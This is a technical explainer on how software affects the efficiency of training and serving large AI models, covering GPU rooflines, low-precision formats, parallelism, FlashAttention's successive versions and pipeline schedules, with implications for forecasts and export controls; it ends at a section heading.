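# Software efficiency in training and serving large AI models: GPU optimisation, communication bottlenecks, and what they mean for forecasts and export controls

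## What compute efficiency means and where it is lost

In work on large AI models, compute efficiency is the amount of training or text generation that a given set of chips delivers. Developers train and run these models on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out thousands of arithmetic operations at once, and a large training run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Published training runs usually stay below half the maximum speed listed on a GPU's data sheet, because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data, other chips or instructions. Software that shortens the waiting lets fewer chips do the same work, as does a better-designed model that needs less arithmetic. The distinction between these two improvements matters to anyone who forecasts AI progress from chip counts or tries to slow it by restricting chips, because they have different limits.

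### What training and generation require

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inside the model, each token is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which the model multiplies by a series of large matrices. The entries of these matrices are the model's parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust every parameter and requires about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about 6N FLOP per token in total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this count and adds a second term for attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens to update each token's vector. That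 term grows with the length of the text.

For texts of moderate length, the second term is small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a figure of 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model on texts of 4,096 tokens, just over six times the parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but needs only about 250 billion FLOP per token, because it is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and so uses only 37 billion of the parameters.

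In training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can multiply thousands of tokens by a weight matrix at once. During generation, the model has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it.

Training also needs a great deal of memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, estimates that Llama 405B needs about 810 GB for the parameters, 1,620 GB for the gradients (the computed adjustments), 4,860 GB for the running averages that the optimiser maintains, and 5,575 GB for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass will need. The total is nearly 13,000 GB. NVIDIA's H100 GPU holds 80 GB, so the model has to be split across at least 161 of them just to fit in memory.

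### Inside a GPU, and between GPUs

NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100 four years ago, and newer chips are much faster but have broadly the same layout. An H100 has 132 compute units, called streaming multiprocessors. Each contains four Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices and add up the results, and 256 KB of very fast memory (about 34 MB across the chip). The multiprocessors also share 50 MB of cache. A large model cannot fit in either, so it is stored in main memory, which is 80 GB of stacked memory chips beside the processor. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, this memory can be read at 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, so reading all of it once takes about 24 milliseconds.

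GPUs in the same server, usually eight, exchange data over NVLink. The H100's NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction, or 900 GB/s in total. InfiniBand, a network of cables and switches, usually connects the servers, and Zhao and colleagues use a figure of 50 GB/s for each 400-gigabit InfiniBand card. Data therefore moves between GPUs in the same server about seven times more slowly than from a GPU's own memory, and between GPUs in different servers nine times more slowly still.

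### The roofline rule

A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU and carries out one step of the model. It copies data from main memory into the small fast memory, does arithmetic on it and writes the result back. The arithmetic takes at least the number of FLOP divided by the chip's peak FLOP/s, and the copying takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. If the chip does both at once, the longer of the two times decides. The ratio of FLOP done to bytes moved is the kernel's arithmetic intensity, and with it the rule becomes

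attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph, this is a slope that ends in a flat top, which is why it is called a "roofline". ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), course material from Argonne National Laboratory, calls the corner where the slope meets the top the "machine balance". The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes matrices with zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets the chip skip the zeros. The peak for ordinary matrices is half that, 989 TFLOP/s. Dividing this by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s gives a machine balance of about 295 FLOP per byte.

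A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters, at two bytes each, can be multiplied by 8,192 token vectors at once, as in training, or by a single vector, as when a model generates text for one user.

| | 8,192 tokens together | One token |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.1 trillion | 134 million |
| Bytes moved | 403 million | 134 million |
| Arithmetic intensity | about 2,730 | about 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 1.11 milliseconds | 0.14 microseconds |
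| Time to move the data | 0.12 milliseconds | 40 microseconds |
| Attainable speed | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.35 TFLOP/s |

In the first case, the chip reads each parameter from main memory and uses it thousands of times. In the second, it reads the same 134 MB but uses each parameter only once, so arithmetic takes about 0.3% of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would therefore halve the time needed to produce that token, while increasing its peak FLOP/s tenfold would not reduce it.

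*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* (2025) by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the general formula. Multiplying B tokens by a D-by-F matrix in 16-bit numbers has an intensity of BDF / (BD + DF + BF), which is roughly B when B is much smaller than D and F. An H100 therefore needs around 300 tokens in a batch before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. A company serving many users can reach that number by combining their tokens into one batch. This helps with the parameters, which all users share, but not with attention. There, the model reads a separate set of stored results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) for each conversation, so the intensity stays at the same low value however large the batch.

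According to the book, H100s also reach only about 80–85% of their stated peak in practice, even on suitable work, and overlapping data movement with arithmetic can speed up the work by at most a factor of two. Perfect overlap reduces the total time from the sum of the two times to the longer one, and the sum is never more than twice the longer time.

### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range and mantissa bits that set its precision. BF16, the common 16-bit format in training, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The H100 can also multiply two kinds of 8-bit number (FP8), one with four exponent and three mantissa bits, the other with five and two. Compared with BF16, FP8 halves the data and doubles peak speed, to 1,979 TFLOP/s on ordinary matrices. NVIDIA's later GB200 chips reach a peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s in a 4-bit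 format, FP4, and have a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s, according to *LatentMoE* (2026). These smaller formats are less precise. Three mantissa bits, for example, distinguish only eight values between one power of two and the next, so training systems keep the more sensitive steps in wider formats.

Lower precision speeds up arithmetic and memory transfers by similar factors, so the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit hardly changes. It is about 300 tokens on an H100 in either BF16 or FP8, and about 310 on a GB200 in FP4. Storing only the parameters in 8 bits, while still doing the arithmetic in 16, lowers it to about 150 on the H100. For a single user's text generation, which is far below all of these thresholds, halving the bits per parameter roughly halves the time spent reading the parameters.

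### Dividing a model among chips

No single GPU can hold a large model during training, so developers split the work across many GPUs, usually in several ways at once. Each way of splitting it creates its own traffic between GPUs.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The groups then add up their gradients, typically once per training step, so the traffic between them grows with the number of parameters, not the amount of text.

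Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, so the chips must exchange and add partial results in every layer. *How To Scale Your Model* considers two chips that split a 16-bit matrix product along a dimension of size D. The arithmetic takes longer than the transfer only if D/2 exceeds the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by the link's bandwidth. For an H100, D must exceed roughly 4,400 over NVLink, within a server, and roughly 39,600 over InfiniBand, between servers. At a width of 8,192, the transfer would therefore take less time than the arithmetic within a server but almost five times as long between servers. A bigger batch would not help, because both times grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

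Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a consecutive run of layers, called a stage. Each stage sends only its output to the next, so the slow links between servers can handle the traffic. But the later stages are idle until the first outputs reach them, and the early ones run out of work at the end. This idle time is called the pipeline bubble. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it at around 15–25% with four stages.

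Expert parallelism applies only to MoE models and places different experts on different chips. In every MoE layer, each token's vector must be sent to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must be sent back. If a chip handles T tokens, each token uses K experts and the vectors have h entries, the chip sends out close to T × K × h numbers, and the same number come back. NVIDIA's engineers found that, without optimisation, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time in a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several servers.

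A job's speed also depends on which servers it runs on. According to the same guide, a scheduler that scatters a job across random servers in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower by causing network congestion.

### Measuring utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the peak that goes into operations the model needs:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip).

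*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the now-standard definition of model FLOP utilisation from the 2022 paper on Google's PaLM model, which counts only necessary FLOP. To save memory, many training systems discard activations and recompute them during the backward pass. This keeps the chip busy, but the repeated work doesn't count towards utilisation. In tests at the Allen Institute for AI, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues found that recomputing every block of the model lowered peak memory by about a quarter and throughput by about a fifth (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026).

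MFU also differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools display. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) explains that GPU utilisation can stay high in memory-bound work while MFU falls.

MFU figures from different teams are hard to compare because teams calculate them differently. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) leaves the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, out of its parameter count, but not everyone does. Zhao and colleagues give two values for the same DeepSeek-V3 training: 43.7% if the count of operations includes the half of the attention matrix that the model does not need, and 38.9% if it does not. Both values use the BF16 peak as the denominator, although much of the arithmetic ran in FP8. Tao and colleagues follow the same convention and state that the result is not utilisation of the FP8 peak. The FP8 peak is twice as high, so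 percentages measured against it would be half as large.

With those cautions, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends aiming for more than 40%, but MoE training can fall well short of that. The training system in *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) averaged 32.9% on clusters of 128 to 12,288 GPUs.

MoE models are less efficient because they have many parameters relative to the arithmetic they do per token. When a dense model doubles its parameters, it also doubles its arithmetic per token, so the memory and communication needed to store and synchronise parameters stay in proportion to the useful work. An MoE model does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller dense model, but it still has to store and update all its experts, and it must also send tokens to them. Its matrix products are also smaller and more uneven, and small products use the Tensor Cores inefficiently. In NVIDIA's measurements,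 matrix products took about 70% of the running time in Llama 3 405B but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3, where much of the remaining time went to routing tokens, rearranging them in memory and launching many short kernels.

### Two kinds of gain

All of this fits into one line:

training output = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × operation efficiency.

The first four factors multiply to give the number of useful FLOP. Operation efficiency is how much training progress each useful FLOP produces. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation do about 10²⁴ useful FLOP. By Zhao and colleagues' counts of FLOP per token, that is enough to train Llama 405B on 0.42 trillion tokens or DeepSeek-V3 on 4.1 trillion. They report comparable or better performance for DeepSeek-V3, their own model, so most of that tenfold difference is an operation-saving gain, meaning the same result from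 fewer FLOP. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would be a hardware-use gain, because either model would train on a quarter more tokens in the same month with the same FLOP per token.

The factors interact in practice, because a change that saves operations can lower utilisation. Tao and colleagues calculate GPU-hours as the FLOP needed divided by the throughput achieved, and illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose an MoE model needs half the FLOP of a dense model whose steps each take 2 units of time. On poor infrastructure, each MoE step takes 1.85 units, so the model trains only 1.08 times as fast as the dense one. On good infrastructure, each step takes 1.2 units, and it trains 1.67 times as fast. In their own early systems, throughput dropped as they added experts, although the useful work per token barely changed. So one benefit of a better training system is that more of the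 saving in operations becomes a saving in GPU-hours.

The two kinds of gain differ most in how far they can go. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a team at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from it, or about 2.1 if the realistic maximum is 85% of the stated peak. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, bases its argument about such optimisations on this ceiling. It includes a guess that they might make a slapdash first implementation twenty times faster. That is possible, but if the whole gain came from utilisation, the implementation must have started at 5% or less, and the gain could not be repeated on the same hardware. The post adds that much of the effort only keeps utilisation from falling, since each larger cluster of faster chips brings new delays.

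Operation efficiency has no such simple cap. Training a model of a given ability presumably requires some minimum number of operations, but nobody knows how far current methods are from it. Better model designs, training methods and data can each reduce the number needed, though not necessarily quickly. Forecasters often include operation efficiency in "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

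Gains from lower precision are hard to classify as hardware or software, because changing the number format also changes the chip's peak speed. Suppose a team gets 400 TFLOP/s from each H100 in BF16 and 600 after moving to FP8. Measured against the BF16 peak, utilisation has risen from 40% to 61%, so the gain appears to come from software (and a very good FP8 run could pass 100%). Measured against the FP8 peak, utilisation is now 30%, and the gain appears to come from the chip's higher peak. The gain required both a chip with FP8 circuits and engineers who could train in FP8 without degrading the model. Either convention works as long as peak and utilisation refer to the same format. The error to avoid is counting the gain twice, by crediting a new chip's low-precision speed to hardware growth and the same saving to algorithmic progress, then multiplying the two. The February post suggests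 that some industry estimates may do this.

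## FlashAttention: a faster kernel that moves less data

FlashAttention is a kernel that runs a model's attention step several times faster than the software it replaced (Dao, Fu and colleagues, *FlashAttention*, 2022). It produces the same result and does slightly more FLOP, but it reads and writes far less main memory. The speedup therefore comes almost entirely from better use of the hardware.

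### The matrix that ordinary attention writes out

For attention, a model turns each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how much the first should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. With the vectors of N tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this becomes

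S = QKᵀ / √d, P = softmax(S), O = PV,

where d is the length of each vector, usually 64 or 128. A model does this many times in parallel, in separate "heads". In language models, a causal mask also removes the scores for later tokens.

Q, K, V and O each have N × d entries, but S and P each have N × N. Ordinary software runs the three steps as separate kernels, so the first writes S to main memory, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P. For a text of 131,072 tokens, S and P would each take up 34 GB per head in a 16-bit format.

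In ordinary attention, the two matrix products take 4N²d FLOP, while writing and reading S and P moves 8N² bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is at most d/2, or 32 FLOP per byte when d is 64. NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor and the GPU used in these experiments, has a peak of 312 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of up to 2 TB/s, so its machine balance is about 156 FLOP per byte. The roofline rule therefore limits ordinary attention with d = 64 to about a fifth of the A100's peak.

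The usual remedy for such memory-bound work is kernel fusion, which combines several steps into one kernel so that intermediate results stay in fast on-chip memory. Compilers do this automatically for operations that process each number separately. Softmax is harder to fuse because every weight depends on the whole row of scores, and S is too large to fit on the chip. Fusion is harder still in training because the backward pass needs P again.

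### Softmax in pieces

The weight for score sⱼ is e^(sⱼ − m) divided by the sum of e^(sₖ − m) over the whole row, where m is the row's largest score. Subtracting m doesn't change the result, because the factor cancels, but it prevents overflow (e⁸⁹ is already too large for a 32-bit number). It seems to require seeing the whole row first. Online softmax, which Milakov and Gimelshein published in 2018, avoids this by correcting earlier work whenever a larger score turns up. For each row, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted total of the values so far (o). When a new block of scores arrives, it computes

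- m′ = the larger of m and the block's largest score
- ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + the sum of e^(sⱼ − m′) over the block
- o′ = e^(m − m′) o + the sum of e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ over the block.

After the last block, the output is o/ℓ.

Suppose one token has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3, the matching values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the kernel handles two scores at a time.

| | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
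| After scores 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.368 + 1 = 1.368 | 3.68 + 20 = 23.68 |
| Old results, rescaled by e^(2 − 4) = 0.135 | 4 | 0.185 | 3.20 |
| After scores 4 and 3 | 4 | 0.185 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.553 | 3.20 + 30 + 14.72 = 47.92 |

The output is 47.92 / 1.553 = 30.86, exactly what softmax over all four scores gives.

FlashAttention applies this to tiles, small rectangular pieces of S. The 2022 kernel loads a block of keys and values into on-chip memory. For each block of queries, it then computes one tile of scores, updates the running results for those rows and discards the tile, so it never stores the full matrix. After the last block of queries, it loads the next block of keys and values and repeats the process.

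In the backward pass, the kernel recomputes each tile of P from Q and K as needed. To do this, it only has to store m and ℓ for each row, or the single number L = m + ln ℓ, since the weight of a score s is e^(s − L). In the example, L is 4.44, so the weight of the score 3 is e^(−1.44), or 0.237. Recomputing P adds a fifth matrix product to the four that the backward pass needs anyway. Recomputation usually saves memory but takes more time. Here it saves time as well, because recomputing a tile on the chip is faster than fetching it from main memory.

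### How much traffic this saves

Let M be the number of entries that fit in on-chip memory. Each block of keys and values fills a fixed share of M, so the number of blocks is proportional to Nd/M. For each block, the kernel passes once over all the queries and outputs, moving a number of entries proportional to Nd. Total traffic is therefore proportional to N²d²/M, compared with Nd + N² for ordinary attention. For long texts, the ratio of FlashAttention's traffic to ordinary attention's is d²/M. About 50,000 16-bit numbers fit into 100 KB, so leaving constant factors aside, the ratio is roughly one twelfth with d = 64 and one third with d = 128.

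Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the traffic and the arithmetic still grow with the square of the text's length. Only the storage that attention needs becomes proportional to the length.

On an A100, with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium and texts of 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention cut memory traffic for the forward and backward passes from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB. The time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the FLOP count rose by 13%. In a separate test, larger blocks meant fewer passes and less time, until at a block size of around 256 other factors, such as arithmetic, limited the speed. This is good evidence that the reduced traffic caused the speedup. An earlier method by Rabe and Staats supports the same conclusion. It also avoided storing the full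 matrix, but it aimed to reduce the memory needed, not the number of reads and writes, and it ran no faster than ordinary attention.

Earlier methods approximated attention to save operations, but often ran no faster. On a set of tasks with 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, an approximate method called Linformer ran 2.5 times as fast as the ordinary model but averaged 54.9% accuracy. FlashAttention ran 2.4 times as fast and averaged 59.8%, about the same as the ordinary model. FlashAttention is mathematically exact, though it adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly. GPT-2 small reached the same score when trained with FlashAttention as with two older implementations.

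The measured speedup depended heavily on the software FlashAttention was compared with. On eight A100s, training GPT-2 small took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's better-optimised Megatron-LM and 9.5 days with Hugging Face's popular code. Training BERT-large, an older language model, took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with NVIDIA's record-setting code.

### New chips, new bottlenecks

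Dao and colleagues warned that such kernels might not transfer from one GPU architecture to another. FlashAttention has since had three successors: *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023), *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026).

| Version | GPU (generation) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 (Ampere) | 25–40% |
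| FlashAttention-2 | A100 (Ampere) | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 (Hopper) | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 (Hopper) | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 (Blackwell) | up to 71% |

These percentages cover the attention kernel alone. For the backward pass, they include the recomputed product as useful work, so they are not quite the same as model FLOP utilisation.

FlashAttention-2 makes better use of the same chip. The A100 does matrix products 16 times faster than other arithmetic, so Dao removed some of the other arithmetic, for example by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. He also split each text across the chip's 108 multiprocessors. The first version gave each head to one multiprocessor, which left some idle when texts were long and batches therefore small.

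The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on it, at 335 TFLOP/s instead of 230. It didn't use the H100's new matrix instructions, and it computed matrix products and softmax one after the other. With a head dimension of 128, each exponential in the softmax comes with 512 FLOP of matrix arithmetic. The H100 computes exponentials at 1/256 of the rate at which it performs matrix FLOP, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix products. In FlashAttention-3, Shah and colleagues had two groups of threads take turns, one computing softmax while the other used the Tensor Cores. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOP/s to between 620 and 640. FlashAttention-3 appeared in July 2024, more than two years after NVIDIA announced the H100.

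On Blackwell, it did not run at all. NVIDIA had replaced the Hopper matrix instruction with a different one that uses a new kind of on-chip memory, as the PyTorch developers explain. The balance between the chip's units had changed too. Zadouri and colleagues give the speed of each unit, from which one can work out how many clock cycles a multiprocessor needs for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys in the forward pass, with d = 128. (The B300 column assumes that its 16-bit matrix units are as fast as the B200's.)

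| | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |

NVIDIA doubled the speed of the matrix units between the H100 and the B200 but did not speed up the exponential units. If the two ran one after the other, the total time would fall only from 3,072 to 2,048 cycles, a 1.5-times speedup. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is the on-chip memory, which takes 3,328 cycles to supply the data for 2,560 cycles of matrix work.

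FlashAttention-4 addresses each of these problems. It calculates 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the general arithmetic units, which introduces far less error than rounding to BF16. It also skips the rescaling step unless the maximum has risen a lot. In the example above, keeping m = 2 throughout would give ℓ = 11.48 and o = 354.08, and the output would still be 30.86. For the backward pass, pairs of multiprocessors share data, which lowers the on-chip memory time to 2,688 cycles. The kernel was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library, cuDNN, though NVIDIA has since adopted many of the techniques and caught up.

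Little speed is left to gain on the B200 without changing the number format. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass with a causal mask, the case that matters for language models. In one profile without a mask, the Tensor Cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the idle time would have raised throughput by only 3.7% at the same clock speed.

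Lower precision can make attention faster still, but the result is no longer exact. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) reports speedups of 1.06 to 1.42 times over the fastest alternative when training with 8-bit attention on Blackwell. The gain is smaller than the doubling in matrix-unit speed from FP8 because the exponentials take as long as before and converting the numbers takes time. 8-bit attention can also leak information that the causal mask is supposed to hide, because blocks of numbers share a scaling factor and a later token can change the factor for earlier ones. In the paper's experiments, a model trained with a leaking kernel appeared to do better when tested with that kernel, but did worse with exact attention.

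Kernels other than attention also need rewriting for new chips, and this continues after Blackwell. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026) describes moving matrix-product kernels from the B200 to NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, which has almost four times the peak FP4 speed but less than three times the memory bandwidth. The old kernels ran on the new platform but reached only 42–44% of its peak speed. A redesign raised the FP4 kernel from 14.7 to over 22 PFLOP/s (thousand TFLOP/s), out of a possible 35. Chips of the same generation can also differ, and according to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for consumer Blackwell cards cannot fully exploit the data-centre version. Better tools make the rewriting easier. FlashAttention-4's forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for its predecessor, and AI agents can now write attention kernels too, as in *Ask, Don't Equip*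 (2026).

### From the kernel to the whole run

A faster attention kernel speeds up only the part of training that is attention. If that part takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole run:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Dao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on eight A100s with texts of about 8,000 tokens. Switching from FlashAttention to FlashAttention-2, which is about twice as fast, raised the speed of the whole run from 170 to 220 TFLOP/s per GPU, a factor of 1.29. If attention had been taking a fraction p of the time, then 1.29 = 1 / (1 − p/2), which gives p ≈ 0.45. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have made the run only 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. With texts of about 2,000 tokens, the same switch raised the speed from 189 to 196 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 4%, which implies that attention had been taking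 only about 7% of the time.

By the same formula, a 7.3% faster kernel would speed up the 8,000-token run by about 3%. These tests used a single server, and attention takes an even smaller share of the time in a run on thousands of GPUs, where some time is spent waiting for other servers.

Dao's fastest run, with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, reached 225 TFLOP/s, or 72% model FLOP utilisation. That figure includes computation for the half of the attention matrix that the causal mask removes. Excluding that half would lower utilisation to about 60%.

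### Longer texts became affordable

Before FlashAttention, storing the N × N matrix also limited the length of text that fit in memory. Without that limit, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on texts of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, compared with the 4.7 days Megatron-LM had needed with 1,024. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell from 18.2 to 17.5. The kernel saved no operations, but it made training on longer texts practical, which led to a better model in less time.

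FlashAttention made some tasks possible for the first time. In Path-X, a model is given an image of 128 by 128 pixels as a sequence of 16,384 tokens and must determine whether a path connects two points. Earlier models of this type had either run out of memory or done no better than chance, but one with FlashAttention got 61.4% right. Longer inputs did not always improve results. On a set of court cases, the score rose from 72.2 with 512 tokens to 80.7 with 8,192, then fell to 79.2 with 16,384.

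FlashAttention does not shrink the KV cache, which serving systems manage with other techniques such as paging. It also does not change how the amount of arithmetic grows with the length of the text. Attention work per token grows in proportion to that length, so a kernel that is twice as fast can handle text twice as long in the same time per token. Dao described the gain from FlashAttention-2 in these terms, as training with 16,000 tokens of context for the same price as 8,000 before.

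## Pipeline schedules: keeping every GPU busy

In a pipeline, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a consecutive run of a model's layers. GPUs spend part of every training step waiting for work, and a faster kernel does not help a GPU while it waits. The length of the wait depends on the schedule, which is the order in which the GPUs do their forward and backward passes. A better schedule is a hardware-use gain because it shortens the wait.

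### Why developers cut models into stages

Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Tensor parallelism needs very fast links, so Meta kept it within servers of eight GPUs. To spread the model further, Meta could have divided the parameters among the servers and had each server fetch the ones it lacked, layer by layer. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, explain why this would have been slow. In the forward pass, a GPU does 2 FLOP per token for each two-byte parameter it receives, or 1 FLOP per token per byte. Each training step covered 16 million tokens, or about 8,192 per server, so each GPU would have done about 8,192 FLOP per byte received, but an H100 on a 50 GB/s network needs about 19,800 to stay busy.

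A pipeline sends much less data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that, for four texts of 2,048 tokens and a model width of 8,192, a stage outputs about 130 MB, which takes 2.6 milliseconds to send over InfiniBand.

The disadvantage is idle time, called the pipeline bubble. If a whole batch moved through 16 stages in one piece, only one stage would work at a time, and each would be idle for 15/16 of the step. The next batch cannot fill the gap because it needs the updated parameters. Asynchronous designs let GPUs keep working with outdated parameters, which removes the bubble but changes the training. Developers of large language models mostly use synchronous schedules.

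### GPipe and one-forward-one-backward

At Google, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, split each batch into M micro-batches, so that the second stage can work on the first micro-batch while the first stage works on the second. With K stages, the forward passes take M + K − 1 time slots, and each stage is busy for M of them. The backward passes follow the same pattern in reverse, so the idle share of the step is

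(K − 1) / (M + K − 1).

With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, the bubble fraction is 15/79, or 19%. Huang and colleagues called the bubble negligible once there are four times as many micro-batches as stages, as there are here, but their measurements fit the formula better than that description. With 32 micro-batches, going from two chips to eight made a language model train 3.5 times as fast. The formula predicts a factor of 3.4, compared with 4 if there were no bubble.

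GPipe finishes all forward passes before it starts any backward pass, so each stage needs the activations of all 64 micro-batches. To save memory, it stores only the activations at the stage boundaries and recomputes the rest. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, estimate that this adds around 20% more computation.

The one-forward-one-backward schedule (1F1B), which comes from *PipeDream* (2018), starts each backward pass as early as possible. After a warm-up, every stage alternates between a forward pass for one micro-batch and a backward pass for another. Each backward pass frees some memory, so the first stage holds activations for at most 16 micro-batches instead of 64. The bubble stays the same size, but the spare memory can still save time, presumably by reducing recomputation. *Scaling Deep Learning Training with MPMD Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) reports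 training steps up to 20% shorter.

Interleaved 1F1B shrinks the bubble by giving each GPU V short runs of layers from different parts of the model instead of one long run. The first micro-batch then reaches the last GPU sooner, and the ratio of idle time to computing time falls from (K − 1)/M to (K − 1)/(V × M). In exchange, the GPUs make about V times as many transfers and need more memory for activations.

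### Splitting the backward pass

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix A. In the backward pass, the layer receives a gradient g for the product Ax and computes two more gradients from it, as *OptPipe* (2025) explains. The first is Aᵀg, the gradient for the layer's input, which the previous stage is waiting for. The second is gxᵀ, the gradient for the weights, which only the optimiser uses, at the end of the step.

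In the backward pass, each pipeline stage computes gradients for its inputs, which the previous stage needs, and gradients for its own weights, which the previous stage doesn't need. Training software had traditionally computed both together, so the previous stage waited for both. Qi and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, separated the two calculations. Input gradients then reach the early stages sooner, and the postponed weight calculations fill gaps at the end of the step. If the forward pass and the two halves of the backward pass take equally long, the bubble (the time GPUs sit idle) shrinks to a third of what it is under the one-forward-one-backward (1F1B) schedule, with the same peak memory.

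With about twice the activation memory, the GPUs can do additional forward passes during the warm-up, and the bubble nearly disappears. This also required a change to the optimiser, because all stages normally wait for a check on the whole model's gradients before they update their parameters. Qi and colleagues let each stage update immediately and undo the update in the rare case that the full check fails. The training losses matched those of 1F1B bit for bit.

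The tests ran a 14.6-billion-parameter model on 16 A100s, with 16 stages and 64 micro-batches. The bubble shares are calculated from the measured running times of individual passes, while the speeds come from complete training steps.

| Schedule | Bubble, share of step | Speed relative to 1F1B | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 20.8% | 1.00 | 32 GB |
| Interleaved 1F1B | 8.5% | 1.07 | 39 GB |
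| Zero-bubble, activation memory as in 1F1B | 10.9% | 1.12 | 33 GB |
| Zero-bubble, twice the activation memory | 0.5% | 1.23 | 51 GB |

Interleaved 1F1B has a smaller bubble than the first zero-bubble schedule but ran more slowly. It should have been 1.16 times as fast as 1F1B, judging by the bubble alone. Qi and colleagues attribute its weaker results across servers to its extra communication. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) makes the same point about schedules in general. Bubble formulas alone are therefore a poor guide to speed.

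A later variant, ZB-V, avoids most of the extra memory. Each GPU holds one block of consecutive layers from the first half of the model and one from the second, so a micro-batch travels from the first GPU to the last and back, in a V shape. On 32 A100s, with a 28.3-billion-parameter model and 128 micro-batches, ZB-V was 17% faster than 1F1B and used 71 GB per GPU, compared with 69 GB for 1F1B.

### DualPipe and its second copy of the model

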